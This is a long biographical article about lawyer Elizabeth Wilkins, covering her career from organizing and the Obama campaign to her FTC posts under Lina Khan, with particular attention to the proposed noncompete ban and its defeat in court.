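# Elizabeth Wilkins: Legal and Policy Career Before, During and After Lina Khan's FTC

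## Education and career before the FTC, to January 2022

Elizabeth Wilkins is an American lawyer who served at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under its chair, Lina Khan, as director of the Office of Policy Planning and as Khan's chief of staff. The office develops the agency's policy, studies markets and advises the commission on longer-term questions. Since February 2025 Wilkins has led the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. She came to competition law late. On the podcast Pitchfork Economics in spring 2024, she recalled warning Khan at her first job interview that she had never taken an antitrust course and knew nothing about the subject.

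The FTC is the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, and it is led by up to five commissioners. Congress created it in 1914, and the FTC Act directs it to prevent unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy. Wilkins put its staff at around 1,400. Khan became chair in June 2021. She belongs to the neo-Brandeisian school, named after Justice Louis Brandeis, which holds that competition law should limit concentrated corporate power and protect workers and small firms as well as consumers. Since about the 1980s, enforcers and courts had mostly followed the consumer welfare standard, the view that competition law should judge conduct mainly by its effect on consumers, chiefly through price, output and quality. If the two largest employers in a town merge but their customers across the country still pay the same prices, an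 enforcer who looks only at those customers may find nothing wrong. A neo-Brandeisian would object that local workers can no longer use the prospect of a job at one employer to bargain with the other.

Wilkins takes Khan's side of this argument and bases her case on the statutes. She told Pitchfork Economics that nobody who enforces civil rights law asks first whether enforcement is economically efficient; Congress wrote its values into the law, and the agency's job is to apply them. The comparison works only if the antitrust statutes are as clear about their purpose as the civil rights laws are, which is much of what the two schools dispute. Robert Bork, the scholar who did most to establish the consumer welfare standard, also appealed to Congress, arguing that its members had wanted consumer welfare in 1890. Defenders of the standard add that prices and output can at least be measured,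 while a company that must also satisfy broader ideas of fairness may not know in advance what is legal. Inside the FTC, Commissioner Christine Wilson sharply criticized the new leadership. In a November 2021 speech quoted by LexBlog, given while Wilkins was still at the White House, Wilson listed mistakes by the neo-Brandeisians that would "almost certainly lead to the failure of their agenda", and she feared grave harm to the agency.

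### Organizing, the Obama campaign and law school

Wilkins earned her bachelor's degree at Yale, graduating magna cum laude according to her FTC biography. Her official biographies don't give the year. The Root, an online magazine of Black news and culture, gave her age as 25 in a March 2009 profile, so she probably graduated in 2005 or 2006 if she finished at the usual age.

Wilkins went into organizing, which involves bringing together people who share a problem and training some of them to lead, so that the group can press a landlord or an employer for change. According to The Root, she helped tenants organize in the Bronx and then worked for a year in the political wing of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). The Roosevelt Institute (2024), announcing her as its next president, said she worked at SEIU 32BJ in Manhattan, the branch for people who clean, guard and maintain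 buildings.

Descriptions of the union job vary. Wilkins told Pitchfork Economics that she started out at SEIU "organizing workers". The Biden transition's staff announcement, in the American Presidency Project's *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members* (2020), lists her as a political organizer. SNAC's *Wilkins, Elizabeth*, an entry in a database of archival biographies, describes the job as "labor policy" in a text that looks like the District of Columbia attorney general's 2015 announcement of her hiring. In most unions, political organizers turn out existing members for elections and legislative fights, whereas workplace organizers sign up people who have no union yet. The Root's account is the closest in time and matches the transition's, so political organizing is the best guess, though she may well have done some of both in a single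 year.

She left the union and moved to Chicago to join Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign as a field organizer. Field organizers recruit volunteers, send them to knock on doors and phone voters, and get supporters to the polls. According to The Root, she worked in Chicago, South Carolina, Maryland, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Michigan. South Carolina, Maryland, Ohio and Pennsylvania held their Democratic primaries in that order between January and April 2008, so the campaign seems to have sent her from one contest to the next. Obama won the first two of these primaries and lost the last two to Hillary Clinton.

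Wilkins's largest job of the campaign was as state field director in Michigan, where she ran the volunteer operation for the general election. The Root reported that she was the only Black woman to be a director in a battleground state. She told the magazine that the day her boss offered her the job, she accepted, went home and threw up. Obama carried Michigan by about 16 points, but that margin is a poor measure of her work because John McCain had pulled his campaign out of the state a month before the vote. Wilkins said people in state after state had told the campaign that Black communities had no culture of volunteering, and that she had enjoyed proving them wrong. She called the Obama operation "a vicious meritocracy" and praised it for teaching thousands of young people that winning elections and community organizing could go together.

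Early in 2009 she followed Obama to Washington and joined the Domestic Policy Council, the White House office that coordinates policy on issues such as education and health, under its director, Melody Barnes. Her SNAC biography lists her as an urban policy and economic opportunity adviser there from 2009 to 2010, and later official biographies use that title or a shorter form of it. The Root, writing as she started, called her a policy assistant. She may have been promoted within the year, or the later biographies may have overstated her title. Either way it was a junior post, as one would expect at 25 or 26. Policy advisers at that level gather evidence, draft memos and work out the details of proposals with the federal departments that would carry them out, while more senior people make the decisions. The biographies don't name any specific program she worked on.

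Wilkins then earned her JD at Yale Law School in 2013. The degree normally takes three years, which fits a departure from the White House in 2010. A Yale Law School notice, also in SNAC, described her as passionate about workers' rights and the lives of people in low-income communities, but open-minded about her next career step.

Wilkins may have written "Silent Workers, Disappearing Rights", a 2013 article in the *Berkeley Journal of Employment and Labor Law* about confidential settlements under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum wage and overtime law. Workers who settle confidentially cannot tell colleagues that they may have the same claim. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, cited the article in its *Amicus Brief Yu v Hasaki Restaurant* (2020), filed in a case over the settlement of wage claims. The article appeared under the name Elizabeth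 Wilkins, and its year and subject also fit, but her official biographies do not mention it, and the attribution remains unconfirmed.

After law school, Wilkins clerked for Merrick Garland, then chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, from 2013 to 2014, and for Justice Elena Kagan of the Supreme Court from 2014 to 2015. A law clerk assists a judge, usually for one year, by reading the parties' briefs, researching the law, preparing the judge for argument and often drafting opinions for the judge to rewrite. Supreme Court clerks also review the thousands of petitions from which the justices choose a few dozen cases to hear. Both posts are among the most sought-after jobs for new law graduates. The D.C. Circuit hears many of the challenges that companies and advocacy groups bring against federal regulations, so its clerks can learn a lot about how far an agency can go before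 a court stops it. Clerks keep their work confidential, and Wilkins's part in any particular case is unknown. She told Yale that the training in legal writing and reasoning would serve her whatever she did afterwards.

### The District of Columbia attorney general's office

Wilkins next worked for the D.C. Office of the Attorney General. Until 2015 the mayor appointed the District's attorney general. Karl Racine, the first to be elected to the post, took office on January 2, 2015, according to UNLV's short biography *Karl Racine*. In the office's *Performance Oversight Testimony* (2018), delivered to a D.C. Council committee that March, he said he was turning a "subordinate" city agency into an independent law office on an equal footing with those of the states. The office's lawyers defend the District government against lawsuits, handle child support cases and prosecute some crimes, mostly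 by juveniles. They also sue on behalf of residents, work that Racine called "affirmative initiatives" and put first in his testimony.

An organization chart from the D.C. Office of the Attorney General (2015) shows that in August 2015 Kim M. Whatley was Racine's chief of staff and the post of senior counsel was vacant. Racine appointed Wilkins senior counsel at the start of November. The headline in the office's *News & Updates* described her as a former Supreme Court clerk.

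She later became chief of staff as well. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General's later summaries of her career omit the date, but it must have been after August 2015, when Whatley still had the job. According to the office, Wilkins's work as senior counsel and chief of staff included helping to set the agency's priorities and giving Racine strategic and legal advice. Racine later named Lisa Raymond, a manager and education advocate, as chief of staff, apparently to succeed Wilkins. He also put Raymond in charge of the office's external affairs, but it is unclear whether Wilkins had run them too.

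Her last post at the D.C. Office of the Attorney General was senior counsel for policy. Racine announced it together with the appointments of a chief operating officer, a communications adviser and a director of consumer protection. The announcement is undated, but Wilkins probably took the post between April 2018 and April 2019, because the office numbers its press releases and this one seems to fall between two that can be dated. The office's *News & Updates* dates the earlier release, which named Toni Jackson a deputy attorney general, to April 6, 2018. The Advoc8te (2019), in *AG Racine Announces Senior Leadership Hires*, reprinted the later one, on three other senior hires, on a neighborhood blog on April 23, 2019. Racine did not describe the post's duties and wrote only that the four appointments together would support the office's policy and enforcement work and its efficiency.

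The achievement most often linked with her years under Racine is the Public Advocacy Division, which he set up to bring together the office's lawsuits on behalf of the public. When he hired Robyn Bender, a former Kentucky official, to lead it, the D.C. Office of the Attorney General listed its subjects as affordable housing, wage theft (employers' failure to pay what they owe), Medicaid fraud, antitrust, abuses by nonprofit organizations, and nonresident families who sent children to District schools without paying tuition. Racine said he was copying other states with elected attorneys general, whose litigation divisions acted as public watchdogs. The office's recruitment notice for Bender's deputy, *Assistant Deputy Attorney General (Public Advocacy Division)*, describes the division as new, and the notice's reference number suggests that it dates from 2017.

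Wilkins was by then one of Racine's closest aides, and an August 2022 profile in *Washingtonian* magazine credited her with helping to start the division. That is plausible, since a senior counsel or chief of staff would typically advise on creating a new division. But neither the announcement of Bender's hiring nor the description of Wilkins's duties in the announcement of her policy post mentions such a role. There is no record of whether she proposed the division, designed it, or helped with hiring and budget.

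Before one Labor Day, the D.C. Office of the Attorney General reported that since 2017 the office as a whole had opened more than 50 wage theft investigations and recovered over $3.2 million for workers. The division's work has since expanded to include civil rights, environmental enforcement and the financial exploitation of older people, according to the office's *Public Advocacy Division* page. The division originally handled both antitrust and workers' pay, which is of some interest for Wilkins's later career. Her remark to Khan suggests that she worked near the antitrust practice in those years without learning antitrust law.

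### The Biden transition and the White House

According to the Roosevelt Institute, Wilkins spent nearly five years with the attorney general, so she left in the summer or early fall of 2020. Politico reported in February 2021 that she had joined the senior leadership of Joe Biden's transition team in the summer of 2020 and worked with its domestic and economic policy teams. Presidential candidates set up transition teams before the election to draft early policy plans, study the federal agencies and look for people to fill thousands of jobs. Wilkins therefore left her post, or at least took leave from it, some months before the election was decided.

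On December 22, 2020, Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris named Wilkins senior advisor to the White House chief of staff. She was one of six people in that day's announcement. According to the biography preserved by the American Presidency Project, she already had the same title on the transition.

Her new boss was Ron Klain, a lawyer who had known Biden for decades and had also clerked at the Supreme Court. The chief of staff runs the president's staff, controls much of what reaches the president and settles disputes among advisers before they reach him. The Associated Press (2020) noted in a December profile of Klain that people often call the post the nation's chief operating officer.

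The Miller Center's *Elizabeth Wilkins*, an entry in the University of Virginia's records of presidential staff, dates her White House service from January 20, 2021, the day of Biden's inauguration, to January 31, 2022. It also lists a second title, special assistant to the president. This is the lowest of three formal ranks for senior White House aides, below assistant and deputy assistant to the president, and it indicates her seniority more than her duties.

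Very little is reported about what she did that year. The transition's announcement describes the appointees' careers but not their future duties. The Miller Center lists only titles and dates, and her FTC biography gives only her title. Someone in her position would ordinarily follow a set of issues for the chief of staff, prepare him for meetings and follow up on decisions with the departments. Her issues were most likely domestic and economic, though this is inferred from her previous job with the transition's policy teams.

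In June 2021 Biden made Khan chair of the FTC, and in July he signed an executive order on competition that encouraged the agency to restrict noncompete clauses, which bar workers from joining or starting a rival business after they leave a job. Klain's staff would have known about both decisions. The biographies mention no role for Wilkins in either. By her own account, she doubted in her first interview with Khan that she was the right person to hire, which suggests that she had not spent the year on antitrust policy. She left the White House for the FTC at the end of January 2022.

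## The two FTC posts and their dates

Wilkins joined the FTC in February 2022 to direct the Office of Policy Planning. By July 2023 she was also chief of staff to the chair, and by late April 2024 she had left the agency. The exact dates of these changes are unconfirmed and some accounts conflict, but the dates of other events help narrow down when each change happened.

### The Office of Policy Planning

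Three bureaus do most of the FTC's work. The Bureau of Competition and the Bureau of Consumer Protection investigate companies and bring cases, and the Bureau of Economics analyzes markets for both. The FTC's *Strategic Plan for Fiscal Years 2022 to 2026* (2025) lists policy planning among the smaller offices that support them. The policy planning office does longer-term work on questions too broad or too new for one case to settle. It also advises staff on cases that raise new or complex issues, according to the FTC. If several investigations involve the same unfamiliar business practice, for example, the office can study it across industries and suggest how the agency should respond.

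Much of the office's output is advocacy, which at the FTC means written comments to state legislatures, regulatory boards, courts, other federal agencies and professional organizations. For example, if a state is considering whether to let nurse practitioners treat patients without a doctor's supervision, the office's lawyers may write to legislators about the likely effects on prices and access to care. The letter isn't binding. The office also publishes reports and holds public workshops where economists, companies and advocates debate a subject. Other parts of the FTC give policy advice too. The general counsel's office handles amicus briefs, which give courts the FTC's view in other people's lawsuits, and the Bureau of Competition has its own policy office.

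Policy planning can also draft regulations, as it did with the proposed ban on noncompete clauses. Wilkins told Pitchfork Economics that she didn't want her team to write the proposal alone, so she involved career staff from across the agency, including some who objected to it. She thought this took longer but produced a better rule, and that people who had been heard were more likely to go along with the result.

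The office can research, advise and draft without asking the commissioners, but only they can commit the agency. A majority must vote to propose a rule, and must vote again to adopt it after the public has commented. A majority must also vote to sue a company or to order companies to supply information for a 6(b) study, an inquiry that can compel answers without a lawsuit. Comments to legislatures normally need a vote too, even when they give only the staff's opinion.

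How much this limited Wilkins depended on who sat on the commission. No more than three of the five commissioners may belong to one party. When she arrived, the commission had two Democrats, two Republicans and an empty seat, so the Republicans could block a proposal by both voting against it. Alvaro Bedoya's arrival in May 2022 gave Khan a Democratic majority. Both Republicans had left by the end of March 2023, and no other Republican joined until Melissa Holyoak took office on March 25, 2024, a date given in Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *FTC Down to Two Commissioners After Former Commissioner Holyoak Leaves* (2025). So for most or all of her time as chief of staff, Wilkins worked for a commission of three Democrats, and Khan needed only one colleague's support to win a vote.

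The FTC's *Office of Policy Planning Organizational Chart* (2021) shows 17 people under Wilkins: 14 attorney advisors, a deputy director, a special counsel for intellectual property, and an adviser on economics and technology. Three of the attorneys were on loan from elsewhere in the agency. The 17 would be a little over 1% of the FTC's staff, based on Wilkins's estimate of its size.

But they may not have been her staff. The chart is labeled "As of January 2021", when Wilkins was just starting at the White House, and its file name suggests January 2020. Bilal Sayyed was running the office in March 2020, according to the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2020). Sarah Mackey, the deputy director on the staff chart, became acting director on January 30, 2021, according to Competition Policy International's *FTC Acting Chair Announces Interim Leadership Appointments*. The chart also omits the economist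 John Kwoka and four technology specialists, whom Khan added to the office in November 2021, according to an FTC announcement. Most likely, someone typed Wilkins's name at the top of an old chart and changed little else. The chart is therefore a reasonable guide to the size of the office but a poor guide to who worked there under her.

### The chief of staff's job

A policy planning director leads one office with a fairly well-defined task. The chief of staff runs the chair's office and coordinates the whole agency on the chair's behalf. Since a government reorganization in 1950, the commissioners have decided cases and rules together, but the chair alone has supervised most of the staff, assigned work and managed spending. The chief of staff helps the chair use those administrative powers. In practice, the job is a smaller version of Klain's at the White House, with bureaus in place of departments.

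Jen Howard, who held the job before Wilkins, told everyone at the FTC in the summer of 2021 to cancel their public speaking engagements, an order that a director of policy planning could not have given to the bureaus. When Khan later lifted the ban, Howard apologized to staff for making them feel that they "do not have our trust and respect", according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Says it Will Allow its Staff to Speak at Conferences Again*.

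The two jobs usually go to different people. They did under Joseph Simons, the chair in 2020, and under Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the acting chair for the first half of 2021. The FTC's *Organizational Directory* (2021) lists Slaughter's chief of staff. Khan also had two people in the jobs at first, and again after Wilkins left.

| When | Chief of staff to the chair | Director of policy planning |
|---|---|---|
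| March 2020 | Molly Crawford | Bilal Sayyed |
| First half of 2021 | Janice Kopec | Sarah Mackey (acting) |
| Spring 2022 | Jen Howard | Elizabeth Wilkins |
| July 2023 | Elizabeth Wilkins | Elizabeth Wilkins |
| April 2024 | Sarah Miller | Hannah Garden-Monheit |

Holding both posts let Wilkins develop a proposal in policy planning and then, as chief of staff, ask the bureaus for the lawyers and economists it needed and present it to Khan. But a chief of staff has to deal with daily emergencies, and the policy planning director is supposed to be free of them so that the office has time for longer-term questions. A chief of staff should also make sure the chair hears objections from around the agency, which is harder when the objections are to her own office's work. It is not known how Wilkins divided her time or whether either problem arose.

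Some of the credit Wilkins later received fits the chief of staff's job better than the policy post. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *Elizabeth Wilkins Joins Economic Liberties as Senior Advisor* (2024), its interim director, Nidhi Hegde, praised her for driving the commission's strategy across industries, including "key suits against Amazon and other monopolists". The commission's bureaus bring such lawsuits, and a policy planning director would normally have little control over them. But Hegde was welcoming a new colleague and didn't describe what Wilkins did in the Amazon case.

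Both posts are political. The Government Publishing Office's *Plum Book* (2024), the official list of political and other senior federal jobs, puts them in the Office of the Chair and classes the people then holding them as noncareer appointees. The agency can hire such appointees without competition, and they usually leave when the administration changes. This weakens a complaint in Legal Newsline's *As court losses mount, Khan remakes FTC with like-minded hires*, which presented Wilkins as one of the people replacing senior attorneys at an agency that had lost 71 staff attorneys since 2021. Robert Bork Jr., a son of the scholar behind the consumer welfare standard, told the outlet that Khan was replacing nonpartisan experts with younger people from "far-left NGOs and progressive centers of power". That may be a fair concern about the career staff, but Wilkins took two jobs that chairs normally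 fill with people they trust, and she came from the White House.

### Arrival and appointment as director

Wilkins probably joined the FTC in February 2022. She was at the White House until the end of January, so she is unlikely to have started earlier, and Legal Newsline gives February as the month she joined. Its reporting drew partly on FTC hiring records released under the Freedom of Information Act, and the month may have come from them. At least one online biography cites a Politico newsletter for the same date, but that newsletter came out on February 11, 2021, almost a year too early to have reported the move.

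Khan announced the appointment some weeks later, along with Anisha Dasgupta's as general counsel. In a chronological list of documents from the FTC, the announcement falls between a statement by two commissioners on the agency's fiscal 2023 budget request and Khan's statement on Bedoya's confirmation. President Biden sent the 2023 budget to Congress on March 28, 2022, and the Senate confirmed Bedoya on May 11, according to the FTC, so the announcement must have come between late March and May 11.

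By then Wilkins was already at work. The FTC wrote in the announcement that she had joined the leadership team and that Kelly Signs, the acting director before her, had returned to the Bureau of Competition. The commissioners approved Dasgupta 4–0, but the FTC reported no vote on Wilkins. Under the 1950 reorganization, the commission must approve the heads of "major administrative units", and the FTC apparently doesn't count policy planning as one. Khan could therefore hire Wilkins without Republican votes. The news may have been delayed because Khan was waiting for the commission to approve Dasgupta.

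Wilkins told Pitchfork Economics that she spent much of her first six months reading, and that people inside and outside the agency kept pointing her to economic analyses when she wanted to start with the statutes and Supreme Court decisions. If she arrived in February 2022, those six months ended around August.

### Promotion to chief of staff

Legal Newsline wrote that Wilkins joined the FTC in both posts at once. That cannot be right, because Howard was still chief of staff. In its spring 2022 announcement, the FTC named Wilkins only as director of policy planning. The outlet probably attached the two titles she held in July 2023 to the date she was hired.

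Howard's departure is a better starting point. The regulatory news service MLex reported in an undated notice, *Khan's chief of staff, Jen Howard, to leave FTC*, that she would leave "later this year". The year was almost certainly 2022, because she had another job by mid-January 2023. That month David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that Howard, the "former chief of staff", had started that Tuesday as the Department of Transportation's chief competition officer. He wrote that the nationwide halt to flights of January 11 had happened a week earlier, so she started on January 17. She must have left the FTC by January 16, 2023, and perhaps weeks earlier.

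Wilkins may have taken over as chief of staff immediately, but nobody seems to have called her that in public for several months. The host of a January 11 conference call introduced her as director of policy planning and the lead staff member on the noncompete proposal (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call with Elizabeth Wilkins*, 2023). The FTC titled her March speech at an event on antitrust and workers *Keynote Remarks of Director Elizabeth Wilkins*. Both events were about policy, so the organizers may have chosen the more relevant of two titles.

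Legal Newsline published the earliest known description of Wilkins as chief of staff on July 12, 2023, the day before Khan testified to the House Judiciary Committee. Wilkins therefore took the post sometime between Howard's departure, in late 2022 or early January 2023, and that date. January 2023 is the best guess, since a chair would be unlikely to leave such a central post empty for long, although someone else could have filled it temporarily.

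### Departure and successors

Wilkins seems to have kept the policy planning post until she left the agency. MLex reported her departure and the arrival of a new policy planning director in a single undated article, *US FTC to see personnel changes*. The FTC's biography of her also lists both her titles together.

Wilkins left the FTC after July 12, 2023, when Legal Newsline described her as still holding both posts. She had left by April 23, 2024, when the American Economic Liberties Project announced that she was joining and said she had formerly held both. Early 2024 seems most likely. Hegde's praise for the Amazon suits suggests that Wilkins was still there when the FTC filed its monopoly case against the company in September 2023, though she could have worked on it and left before the filing. When Pitchfork Economics interviewed her in spring 2024, she said she had nothing to promote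 except "self-care, taking a break", which sounds as if she had left at least a few weeks earlier.

Hannah Garden-Monheit took over policy planning. She came from the White House. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Hannah Garden-Monheit*, she had been special assistant to the president for economic policy there and had directed policy for the Competition Council, which coordinated the administration's work on competition.

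Sarah Miller succeeded Wilkins as chief of staff. She had founded the American Economic Liberties Project, which Wilkins was about to join. The group's 2025 press release, *Economic Liberties Welcomes Founder Sarah Miller*, describes her as senior adviser to the chair and chief of staff "since March 2023". If she had held both posts from that date, she and Wilkins would have been chief of staff at the same time. But in July 2023 Legal Newsline called Miller a special adviser and Wilkins chief of staff, so Miller evidently began as an adviser and became chief of staff when Wilkins left.

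An FTC organization chart from April 2024 shows Garden-Monheit and Miller in their new posts. The chart probably dates from April 2 or later, because it includes Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who took office that day, according to the Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer. Both women still held those posts when the government compiled the 2024 *Plum Book*. After Khan's time as chair, Clarke Edwards served as acting director of policy planning, and Brendan Chestnut was director by May 2026, according to the FTC.

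## Policy work at the FTC and what became of it

When the Roosevelt Institute chose Wilkins as its president, it praised her leadership of the work to ban noncompete clauses first among her work at the FTC. Her office drafted the proposed rule, and she became its main public advocate other than Khan. The commission adopted the final version after she left, and the rule never took effect.

### The case for a ban

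The FTC began studying noncompetes in 2018 through hearings, workshops and reviews of academic research. It started investigating individual companies in 2021, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024). Wilkins told Pitchfork Economics that outsiders had petitioned for a rule well before Biden took office. Staff shared the petitioners' concern, she said, but remembered that Congress had taken away some of the agency's funding in response to its ambitious regulation in the 1970s. In June 2022 Khan confirmed that a rule was coming, according to Center On Executive Compensation's *FTC to Propose Rules Restricting the Use of Noncompete Clauses by Companies*.

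Wilkins began her argument with monopsony, market power on the buyer's side. An employer has it when workers have few other places to work, so it can pay them less without losing them. A noncompete creates this power by contract. Wilkins told The Capitol Forum that a Treasury report had estimated that monopsony might be lowering American wages by as much as 20%, but that figure covers all sources of employer power, not just noncompetes.

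In January 2023 the FTC estimated that about 30 million workers, or 18% of the workforce, had noncompetes, and that a ban could raise wages by nearly $300 billion a year. In the announcement Wilkins said noncompetes held down pay even for workers who hadn't signed one. This can happen because people who can't leave their jobs don't free up openings for others, and because employers have less reason to outbid each other.

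Much of the evidence came from changes in state law. If one state restricts noncompetes and its neighbor doesn't, economists can compare what happens to wages, patents and new businesses on each side of the border. Wilkins said such studies had found that wages rose where noncompetes became harder to enforce, and that race and gender pay gaps narrowed.

On the day of the announcement, Wilkins answered several objections in a PBS NewsHour interview, *Federal Trade Commission proposes ban on non-compete clauses*. One was that workers in a tight job market could just refuse to sign. She replied that many don't know what is in the paperwork they get on their first day, and that some employers ask for a signature only after the job has started. She also said state bans weren't enough, because noncompetes are just as common in contracts in states that ban them, and workers may stay in a job because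 of a clause that no court would enforce. The proposal therefore required employers to tell workers that they were free to leave.

Her answer on training was less complete. Some research suggests that firms invest more in employees who cannot take their new skills to a rival. Wilkins granted that employers could have good reasons for noncompetes, but said they could instead use nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law, or offer employees more to stay. Nondisclosure agreements protect information but do not help employers recover the cost of training. Employers can recover it through ordinary training repayment agreements, which she told The Capitol Forum would remain legal.

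### The proposal and its legal basis

As a first step, the commission announced three noncompete settlements on January 4, 2023, with a Michigan security company and two makers of glass containers. Wilkins used the cases as examples. The security guards faced $100,000 in damages if they broke their noncompetes, a sum they could never pay. In the glass industry, she said, noncompetes bound thousands of workers, so a new company would struggle to find experienced staff.

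The FTC announced the proposed rule the next day, after a 3–1 vote with Wilson against. The government officially published it on January 19, so some accounts give that date. The rule would have banned new noncompetes and canceled existing ones for nearly all workers, including independent contractors and unpaid staff. It made an exception for people selling a business in which they owned at least 25%. Banks and some other employers fell outside it because the FTC has no authority over them.

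The proposal also covered contracts that worked like noncompetes. Wilkins gave the example of a company that provides $1,000 worth of training and demands $100,000 from anyone who leaves within a year. Demanding $1,000 would be fine, but demanding $100,000 might count as a noncompete.

Cases between those extremes were harder, and she often answered questions about them by inviting comments. An article in The National Law Review described her January 11 conference call as the FTC's most significant discussion of the proposal since the announcement. Lawyers at Jenner & Block were less satisfied and titled their article *FTC Director's Comments Continue the Concern and Confusion about Proposed Non-Compete Ban* (Berman, Bradford and colleagues, 2023). Wilkins also gave a five-minute overview at a public forum on February 16, according to the FTC.

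The FTC based its legal case on two sections of the FTC Act. Section 5 bans unfair methods of competition and lets the agency bring cases against companies that use them. Section 6(g) lets it "make rules and regulations for the purpose of carrying out" the law. The FTC argued that together these sections allowed it to declare a practice unfair across the whole economy instead of suing one employer at a time.

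Wilkins told The Capitol Forum that this authority was "pretty clear", that the agency had used it before and that a federal appeals court had upheld it. She thought the FTC might even be obliged to act, since Congress had given it the power and its research had found widespread harm. That court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled in 1973 that Section 6(g) covered substantive rules, which bind companies rather than just organize the agency's own work. But the D.C. Circuit's decisions don't bind courts in other parts of the country, and the FTC had issued no substantive rule under Section 6(g) since 1978.

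### The final rule and its defeat

The FTC says it received more than 26,000 comments by the April 2023 deadline, over 25,000 of them in favor of a ban. Commenters are not a representative sample of the public, but Wilkins told Pitchfork Economics that public support had invigorated staff who had feared a backlash.

The commission adopted the final rule on April 23, 2024, with three Democrats voting for it and two Republicans against. Ryan LLC, a tax services firm in Dallas, sued to stop it the same day. Wilkins had left the agency before the vote and the lawsuits, court rulings and repeal that followed. She was there for most of the year in which staff reviewed the comments, but it is unclear how much of the final text they finished under her.

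The final version was slightly milder. Senior executives, defined as people in policymaking positions who earned more than $151,164 a year, would keep their existing noncompetes, though employers could not give them new ones. Employers no longer had to formally cancel other workers' noncompetes, but they had to tell those workers that the clauses would not apply. The FTC predicted that the rule would raise the average worker's earnings by $524 a year and add over 8,500 new businesses annually.

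Wilkins told Pitchfork Economics that the final rule could raise wages by over $400 billion in ten years, or a little over $40 billion a year. Fifteen months earlier, the estimate had been nearly $300 billion a year. The size of the drop suggests that these forecasts depended heavily on the economists' assumptions.

On July 3, 2024, Judge Ada Brown of the federal court in Dallas blocked the FTC from enforcing the rule against Ryan and the business groups that had joined its suit. On August 20 she set the rule aside nationwide, two weeks before it was due to take effect. She concluded that Section 6(g) was a "housekeeping statute". It is seventh in a list of twelve mostly investigative powers and provides no penalty for breaking a rule, which Congress usually included when it wanted an agency's rules to have the force of law. The FTC had not claimed the power to make such rules until 1962.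 In 1975 Congress expressly let the agency write binding rules against unfair or deceptive practices, but it did not do the same for unfair methods of competition.

The FTC had a reasonable answer to the last point. The 1975 law also stated that it did not affect "any authority" the agency had to make competition rules, and Congress passed it only two years after the D.C. Circuit recognized that authority. Brown replied that leaving a power alone is different from granting it. Other judges were divided. In July 2024, a Pennsylvania judge refused to block the rule and thought the FTC probably had the power. On August 15, a Florida judge sided with the challengers but protected only the company that had sued.

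Brown also found the rule arbitrary, challenging the evidence that Wilkins had relied on. The studies compared states with stricter and looser policies, but no state had a ban as broad as the FTC's. Research showing that wages rise when courts enforce fewer noncompetes doesn't settle whether to ban nearly all of them, including those that well-paid specialists negotiate with a lawyer's help, though Wilkins had said that the breadth of the research justified the breadth of the proposal. Brown faulted the FTC for not explaining why it hadn't targeted the most harmful clauses.

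The Biden administration appealed. After Donald Trump returned to office, the government asked the appeals courts in March 2025 to pause the cases, and on September 5 the commission voted 3–1 to drop them, according to the FTC. According to Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025), many had seen the ban as a signature accomplishment of the Biden-era commission. The agency removed the rule from the federal code on February 12, 2026, according to the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda*.

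Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the rule in 2024 and was now chairman, explained the decision in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). He agreed that noncompetes could be "pernicious" but called the rule "unlawful six ways from Sunday". He complained that Khan's commission had spent thousands of hours on a rule that never helped a single worker, and had brought only four noncompete cases in four years. His own commission had just stopped a pet cremation company from using noncompetes and would pursue other companies case by case.

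He was right that the rule freed nobody, but the settlements with the security and glass companies, which were part of the same campaign, did free workers. Another weakness of case-by-case enforcement, as Wilkins pointed out on television, is that employees don't learn from an order against another company that their own noncompetes are invalid. Ferguson planned to send warning letters to firms in the worst industries, which might help a little. Wilkins kept defending the rule after leaving government, including in a 2025 article, *Employers Want to Trap You in Dead-End Jobs*.

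### Prescription drugs and infant formula

*Washingtonian*'s August 2022 profile also named Wilkins as a leader of the FTC's inquiries into prescription drug prices and the infant formula shortage. Both inquiries produced reports, but her part in them is much harder to trace than her work on noncompetes.

The drug inquiry was a 6(b) study of pharmacy benefit managers, companies that manage prescription drug coverage for insurers and employers and negotiate with drug makers and pharmacies. Three of them controlled 80% of the market, according to the law firm Haug Partners, and the largest had ties to insurers and pharmacies. A benefit manager that shares an owner with a pharmacy chain has an incentive to send patients to that chain and to pay independent pharmacies less.

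Khan's first attempt to start the study failed on February 17, 2022, when the commission split 2–2. Wilson thanked the Office of Policy Planning, among other teams, for its work on the plan. Wilkins had arrived only that month, so her predecessors must have done most of the office's work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *PBMs and the FTC*, a hostile account from a business lobby, says the agency's chief economist quit the day before the vote, "apparently" because he thought the study was biased.

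The commission unanimously approved a revised study that June and ordered the six largest pharmacy benefit managers to supply information about their business practices. The questions covered the fees they charged independent pharmacies, the ways they steered patients to pharmacies they owned, and the rebates they received from drug makers.

The first interim report came out in July 2024, after Wilkins had left. It argued that mergers had given the largest managers great power over drug prices and the survival of independent pharmacies. *The FTC Goes Evidence-Free*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, accused Khan of ignoring years of research on the managers' value. The interim report did rely on limited data, partly because some of the companies had been slow to hand over documents. A second report, in January 2025, had firmer numbers. It found that over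 about five years, the three largest managers' pharmacies had taken in $7.3 billion more for certain specialty generic drugs than the drugs' estimated cost. The FTC had also sued those three managers over insulin prices in September 2024.

The formula shortage began in February 2022, when Abbott Nutrition, the largest maker of powdered formula, closed its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, because of possible bacterial contamination. The FTC opened its inquiry in May and asked the public about scams, shortages, and how the industry had come to depend on so few companies and factories.

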